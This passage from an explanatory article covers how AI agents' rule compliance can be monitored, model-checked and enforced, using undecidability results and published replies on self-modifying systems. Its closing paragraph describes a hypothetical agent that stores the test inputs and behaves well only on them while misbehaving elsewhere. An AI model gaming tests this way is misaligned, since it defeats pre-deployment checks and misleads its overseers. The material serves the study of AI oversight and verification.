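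Wang and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a self-driving system that does not use a language model. In all seven scenarios, ProbGuard gave a warning before the car broke a rule. At θ = 0.3, the average warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds, depending on the scenario, and there were no false alarms on safe drives. At θ = 0.5, the false-alarm rate was 75%. The longest average warning time, 38.66 seconds, came at θ = 0.7, but there ProbGuard also raised an alarm on every safe drive, so a monitor that always raised an alarm would have done as well on both warning time and false alarms.

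Thirty runs are too few for a statistical guarantee. Estimating the probability of staying safe with 95% confidence and an error of at most 0.1 requires between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the household tasks, and 185 to 1,016 for driving. The driving figures are for a version of step 3 that does not add 1 to the counts. The tests are therefore evidence that the warnings can help in these settings, but they do not show that the probabilities are accurate.

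Even with enough runs, the guarantee would assume that the current state contains everything relevant to the future. That assumption fails in the stove example because the state's only information about time is whether the limit has passed. A robot that has been away for one minute is therefore in the same state as one that has been away for nine. ProbGuard gives both the same probability of staying safe, although the second has only one minute left to return.

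A developer could fix this by adding a state for each minute, as the traffic rules do with their countdown. The robot's notes are harder to include. One robot may have written a reminder to turn off the stove while another has not, and ProbGuard cannot distinguish them unless the developer includes the reminder as a fact. If the notes can grow without limit, no finite list of facts can distinguish all their possible contents.

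## Will this agent ever break the rule? Proof before deployment

Before deploying the office agent, the manager may want to know whether any of its possible runs would break a rule. The manager can sometimes find out from a complete description of the agent, but not from a log. If the agent has finitely many configurations, a standard method always gives the answer, for both safety and liveness rules. No method works for every agent with unlimited memory.

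### Searching for a bad cycle

The standard method is model checking. Vardi and Wolper (1986), in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Automatic Program Verification*, based it on automata, and it has three steps:

1. Build a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the traces that break the rule.
2. Combine it with the agent. Each state of the combination is a pair, made up of a configuration of the agent and a state of the automaton. An event can occur only if both allow it.
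3. Search for an accepting cycle. This is a path from the start to a pair whose automaton state is accepting, followed by a path of at least one event back to the same pair.

If there is an accepting cycle, the agent can break the rule by entering it and repeating it forever. Conversely, any trace that breaks the rule visits accepting pairs infinitely often. There are only finitely many pairs, so the trace must return to one of these accepting pairs, which completes an accepting cycle. The search therefore finds a violation exactly when one is possible.

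Consider a small office agent and the rule that every request eventually gets an answer.

| Agent's state | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| ready (start) | *idle* | ready |
| ready | *request* | searching |
| searching | *look up* | replying if it finds the record, otherwise searching |
| replying | *answer* | ready |

The automaton for violations has two states. It starts in *watching* and can stay there on any event. On any request, it can instead guess that no answer will ever come and move to *abandoned*, the accepting state. It stays there on every event except *answer*, for which it has no transition.

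| Pair | What can follow |
|---|---|
| ready, watching | the same pair on *idle*; on *request*, searching with either watching or abandoned |
| searching, watching | the same pair, or replying and watching |
| replying, watching | ready and watching |
| searching, abandoned | the same pair, or replying and abandoned |
| replying, abandoned | nothing |

The pair "searching, abandoned" can follow itself, so it forms an accepting cycle. The corresponding trace is a request followed by endless look-ups for a record the agent never finds.

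Suppose the developer now limits the agent to two look-ups per request, after which it replies whether or not it has found the record. The searching state splits into a first and a second search, and the abandoned pairs lead from the first search to the second or directly to the reply, but never back. There is no accepting cycle, so the agent answers every request in every possible run, which no monitor could establish from a log.

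The developer could instead assume that every search eventually succeeds. To express this, we make "ready" and "replying" the accepting states of the agent's own automaton, which excludes endless searching. A violation must then visit accepting states of both automata infinitely often, though not necessarily at the same steps. Vardi, in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Linear Temporal Logic*, gives an example in which one automaton is in an accepting state only at even steps and the other only at odd steps. Both accept the trace, but a combined automaton that requires them to be in accepting states at the same step rejects it. This mistake could hide a violation. Vardi's construction avoids it with a pointer that records which automaton must reach an accepting state next and switches to the other once it does.

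Safety rules need a simpler search than the one general methods use, which looks for bad cycles. For the deletion rule, we only have to check whether the agent, combined with the three-state monitor, can reach the violated state. Kupferman and Vardi study safety rules separately for this reason.

### Too many configurations to search

*Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) gives the running time of model checking as O(|M| · 2^|φ|), where |M| is the size of the agent's transition graph and |φ| is the length of the rule's formula. For a short rule, the exponential factor is small, so the main obstacle is the size of the graph.

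Practical tools create pairs only as the search reaches them. In *Comparison of Algorithms for Checking Emptiness on Büchi Automata* (2009), Gaiser and Schwoon tested several search algorithms and found one about 33% faster on average than the algorithm in Spin, a widely used model checker. *Variations on Multi-Core Nested Depth-First Search* (2011) describes algorithms that divide the search among processor cores. Such speedups don't make it feasible to search the roughly 10^5,000,000 possible contexts of a language model with a million-token window.

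Memory is less of an obstacle. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* also gives a space bound of O((log |M| + |φ|)²). One full context takes 16.6 million bits, and squaring that gives about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ bits, or 34 terabytes, leaving out the constant factor. A data centre has that much memory. The question is decidable, meaning that some program would always answer it correctly eventually, but answering it by enumeration is intractable, meaning that the search would never finish in practice.

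For some rules, we can avoid the enumeration by leaving the model out of the proof. Suppose every deletion must pass through the two-state gate for the deletion rule. We replace the model with a component that can propose any event at any time, and combine it with the gate. The combination has two reachable states and never allows an unapproved deletion, so the proof covers any model connected to the gate. The proof can't show that the agent answers every request, because a component that can propose anything can also propose look-ups forever.

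### An agent that deletes a file if a program halts

Model checking is guaranteed to finish only because the number of states is finite. *Hybrid Automata for Formal Modeling and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015) notes that model checking is undecidable for general hybrid automata, which combine discrete states with continuous quantities such as speed. Giving an agent unlimited memory also makes model checking undecidable.

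Suppose the office agent is Turing-complete because it can read and write files of any length. For any program p, a developer can write an agent Aₚ that does the following:

1. It simulates one step of p.
2. If p has not halted, it looks up a record and returns to step 1.
3. If p has halted, it deletes a file without approval and then stays idle.

Aₚ breaks the deletion rule exactly when p halts. If a checker could determine for every agent whether it ever breaks the rule, the checker could also determine for every program whether it halts. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this.

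Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) describe a more direct argument in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. Given any checker, we can build an agent that runs the checker on the agent's own code. If the checker reports that the agent is safe, the agent deletes a file without approval. If it reports that the agent is unsafe, the agent only looks up records, so the checker is wrong in both cases. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) had already used the halting problem in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* to argue that no program can decide in general whether an AI system would harm people.

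We can still confirm a violation by running the agent in isolation for one step on every input sequence of length one, then for two steps on every sequence of length two, and so on. If some run breaks the deletion rule, this search finds it after finitely many attempts. If none does, the search goes on forever, and we never learn whether a violation is still to come. The agents that keep the deletion rule therefore form a co-recursively enumerable (co-RE) set, meaning that a program can identify any agent outside the set in finite time.

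### Why the request rule is harder

For the rule that every request gets an answer, running the agent can't confirm even a violation. Take a program q that accepts any natural number as input. An agent handles its nth job by running q on n, and it answers when q halts. The next request after an answer starts a new job. This agent keeps the rule exactly when the following is true:

for every n, there is a number of steps t such that q halts on n within t steps.

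To refute this statement, we would need an n on which q never halts, and no finite run can show that. To confirm it by running q, we would have to test infinitely many values of n. By a standard result, no program can list exactly the programs that halt on every input, and none can list exactly those that don't. So no program can list exactly the agents that keep the request rule, or exactly those that break it.

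The deletion rule has only a "for every": for every t, the agent commits no violation in its first t steps. A single counterexample t is enough to refute it. A device that solved the halting problem could decide the deletion rule by determining whether the search for a violation ever halts. For the agent that runs q, the device could check one n after another and would eventually find a violation if there were one, but otherwise the checking would never end.

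With a deadline, the rule no longer allows an answer at any later time, so one late answer violates it. There is still no algorithm that can decide in advance whether an arbitrary Turing-complete agent will always meet the deadline, but running the agent can confirm a violation if one occurs.

### What Rice's theorem excludes

Henry Gordon Rice generalised the halting result in the early 1950s. Rice's theorem concerns properties of the function a program computes, rather than properties of its text, such as length. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

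We assume that every step of the agent adds an event, even if only *idle*, so traces contain slightly more information than the function. Some rules therefore remain decidable for every agent. For example, we can check "the first event is a request" by running the agent for one step on each possible input.

An ω-regular rule remains decidable exactly when it is strongly monitorable, meaning that a fixed number of events always settles whether it is kept or broken. For any other rule, the monitor's undecided states contain a loop, so an agent can repeat some sequence of events forever without the monitor reaching a verdict. Suppose the agent repeats this sequence while simulating a program p. If p halts, the agent switches to events that break the rule if endless repetition would have kept it, and keep it otherwise. A checker for the rule would then have to decide whether p halts.

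These results rule out a single method that is right about all programs, but we can still prove things about a particular agent. An agent with no way to delete files can't break the deletion rule, however much memory it has, and the proof about the two-state gate also holds for Turing-complete agents. A checker can also refuse to approve anything it can't prove safe. For example, to guarantee that programs halt, it could accept only those that halt within 100 steps, but it would then reject a program that halts at step 101.

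For any fixed proof system that proves only true statements, some agent never breaks the deletion rule, but the system contains no proof of this. Otherwise we could decide the halting problem by searching for a proof and a violation at the same time, since one search would always succeed. Developers can avoid such agents by choosing a design for which they have a proof.

### What analysis, monitoring and rewriting can enforce

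A rule may still be easy to enforce even if no program can check in advance, for every agent, whether the agent will obey it. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compared three ways of enforcing policies on untrusted programs. It modelled a program as a Turing machine that records its observable events on a separate tape, and allowed the enforcement mechanism to read the program's text.

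| Mechanism | What it does | Policies it can enforce | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| static analysis | accepts or rejects a program before it runs | exactly the decidable ones | the program halts within 100 steps |
| execution monitoring | watches a running program and intervenes | some, but not all, of the co-RE ones | the program never writes to the disk's boot sector |
| program rewriting | changes a program before it runs | all satisfiable decidable ones and some that are not even co-RE | the program behaves as if a secret file did not exist |

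The deletion rule resembles the boot sector rule. A monitor running beside Aₚ can wait until the agent tries to delete a file and then block the deletion, so it doesn't have to predict whether p will halt.

A rewriter must always produce a program that obeys the policy, and if the original program already obeyed it, the new one must be equivalent to the original. To enforce the secret-file policy, a monitor would have to compare the program's behaviour with what it would have done without the file. Two equivalent runs need not match step by step, so the monitor might have to wait forever. A rewriter can instead remove the file from every directory listing the program receives, without determining whether the original program would have broken the policy.

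The paper also corrects an earlier account of monitoring. Schneider argued in 2000 that monitors can enforce only safety properties, and Viswanathan added the condition that a program must be able to check every finite prefix. Without that condition, "the program eventually halts" would count as enforceable, because the first event in this model contains the program's text, and a detector that need not be computable could reject a non-halting program as soon as it started. The policies that meet both conditions are exactly the co-RE policies.

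Hamlen and colleagues show that this class is still too large, for two reasons. First, a monitor's own intervention can break the policy. For instance, a monitor that can only halt programs can't enforce "the program never halts", although that policy is co-RE.

The second reason is timing. Suppose the office agent can declare that it has finished with a shared account. The system then gives the account to another agent but can't stop the first from using it again. A policy forbids agents from using an account after declaring that they have finished with it. To prevent violations, a monitor would have to block the declaration whenever the agent might still use the account, which is undecidable. A monitor that waits for the forbidden use detects every violation, but by then two agents may be using the account at once. Checking at the declaration and checking at the use classify the same programs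 as compliant, so the earlier analysis could not distinguish them.

Hamlen and colleagues therefore propose that monitors can enforce the policies that are both co-RE and enforceable by rewriting. The rewritten program includes the monitor's interventions and must itself obey the policy, which rules out both problems.

Static analysis can cover more policies if the developer supplies a proof. In proof-carrying code, the recipient checks a proof that comes with the program, then runs the program without restrictions. No program can decide for all code whether that code obeys the deletion rule, but a program can check whether an attached proof is valid. The developer has to find the proof, which is the hard part.

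### Guaranteeing that the agent halts

Melo and colleagues conclude from Rice's theorem that developers should build AI systems from components with proven properties instead of trying to verify arbitrary systems afterwards. They also want the architecture to guarantee that the system halts. They assume a judge function that returns "true" if an output is acceptable for a given input, but they leave open how to define it.

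A single pass through a neural network always halts. If the input has L bits, a program could test all 2^L inputs, which Melo and colleagues describe as decidable but intractable. They prefer to run the judge on each output and replace any rejected output with one it accepts. But an agent runs the model in a loop that may never end, so they add a step counter, or a parameter inside the model that eventually forces it into a final state.

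They argue that once halting is guaranteed, other properties become decidable. This holds if the number of steps has a fixed limit, but not if halting alone is guaranteed. Consider an agent that reads a number n, simulates p for n steps, deletes a file without approval if p halts in that time, and then stops. It halts on every input, but whether it can break the deletion rule depends on whether p halts. With a limit of T steps, an agent can read at most T symbols of input, so a program can test every case. The proposed step counter provides such a limit.

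The limit has to cover everything the agent remembers. If the office agent stops every evening and resumes in the morning with the same files, its work over many days has no step limit. If it starts every day from the same blank state, checking one day's possible runs covers every day.

Not every rule requires the agent to halt. Melo and colleagues worry that the judge may never see the output of a system that doesn't halt. A gate on tool calls avoids this by judging each call when the agent proposes it, so it can enforce the deletion rule on an agent that runs forever. Halting can break the request rule, because a request that arrives after the agent stops never gets an answer.

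Melo and colleagues also suggest giving the system the utility function

U(t, s) = R(s) − αe^(βt),

where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s, and the cost grows with the operating time t until it exceeds any reward. This guarantees halting only if the system really acts to maximise U. But their paper is mainly about inner alignment, the problem that a trained system may pursue a different objective from the one its developers specified. A counter in the surrounding software does not depend on the system's objectives.

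They accept that a decidable question can be intractable, and suggest a limit of around 2⁸⁰ states instead of 2^1,000,000. A computer that tested 10¹⁸ states per second would need two weeks to check 2⁸⁰. But an agent with 2⁸⁰ states has 80 bits of memory, or ten bytes, which is less than five tokens of text from a vocabulary of 100,000. An agent within this limit could store almost nothing, so checking every state is not a realistic way to verify language-model agents.

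### Every finite system and this finite system

In June 2026, Gumbau Mezquita replied that restricting AI to finite machines that halt does not solve the problem. The reply relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no program can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether it is true in all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita treats possible hardware configurations as finite structures and concludes that no program can certify safety across all of them.

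Suppose we give the agent Aₚ n bytes of storage and make it stop if the storage runs out. For any particular n, it has finitely many configurations, so a search can decide whether it breaks the deletion rule. But Aₚ keeps the rule for every n exactly when p never halts, so no program can decide, for every p, whether Aₚ keeps the rule at all storage sizes. This matters to a developer whose customers may run the agent on machines of any size.

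An operator who deploys one agent on one machine has only one value of n to consider. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can decide any such case, so Trakhtenbrot's theorem does not refute a proposal to limit a particular agent's steps and memory. It also doesn't rule out a single proof that covers all sizes. For instance, the proof about the two-state gate doesn't depend on how much storage the agent has.

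The reply also argues that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable, because even checking one fixed structure is PSPACE-hard in the worst case. This conclusion assumes that P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, differs from PSPACE, which nobody has proved. Gumbau Mezquita also infers that some specifications would need exponential time, but the assumption rules out only polynomial time. Worst-case hardness also doesn't show that a particular short rule is hard to check.

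Gumbau Mezquita illustrates intractability with chess, which has about 10⁴⁴ positions, a finite number but too many to examine. Yet some facts about all of them have short proofs. For example, a bishop always stays on squares of its starting colour, because every diagonal move preserves the colour. The proof about the gate likewise shows that each step preserves a simple condition, without listing the model's contexts. Such proofs are much harder to find for rules about what the agent's answers mean, because no simple condition on events captures those rules.

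### Agents that change themselves

The second part of the reply concerns AI systems that rewrite their own code. For certain kinds of self-modification, Gumbau Mezquita proves that no program can decide for every system whether the next version will have the same safety status as the present one. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety.

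This conclusion does not follow, because the theorem only rules out a method that works for every system, and the certificate covers a single system. Suppose an agent rewrites its planning code every night, but all its deletions pass through a gate that it can't alter. Its behaviour may never stop changing, but every version obeys the deletion rule. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that the theorem may not apply if a developer restricts which changes the system can make.

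The reply also argues that an adequate supervisor must be as general as the AI it supervises, so it would need its own supervisor, and so on forever. But for the deletion rule, a supervisor with three states is adequate, however capable the agent is. The argument is stronger for rules that require the supervisor to understand what the agent writes.

Another result in the reply applies to testing before deployment. If a verifier observes an agent's behaviour only on a finite set of inputs fixed in advance, some agent passes every test and misbehaves on all other inputs. Such an agent could contain a list of the test inputs and behave well only on those. Adding tests doesn't solve the problem, because another agent could contain the longer list. A verifier that also reads the agent's code might find the list.
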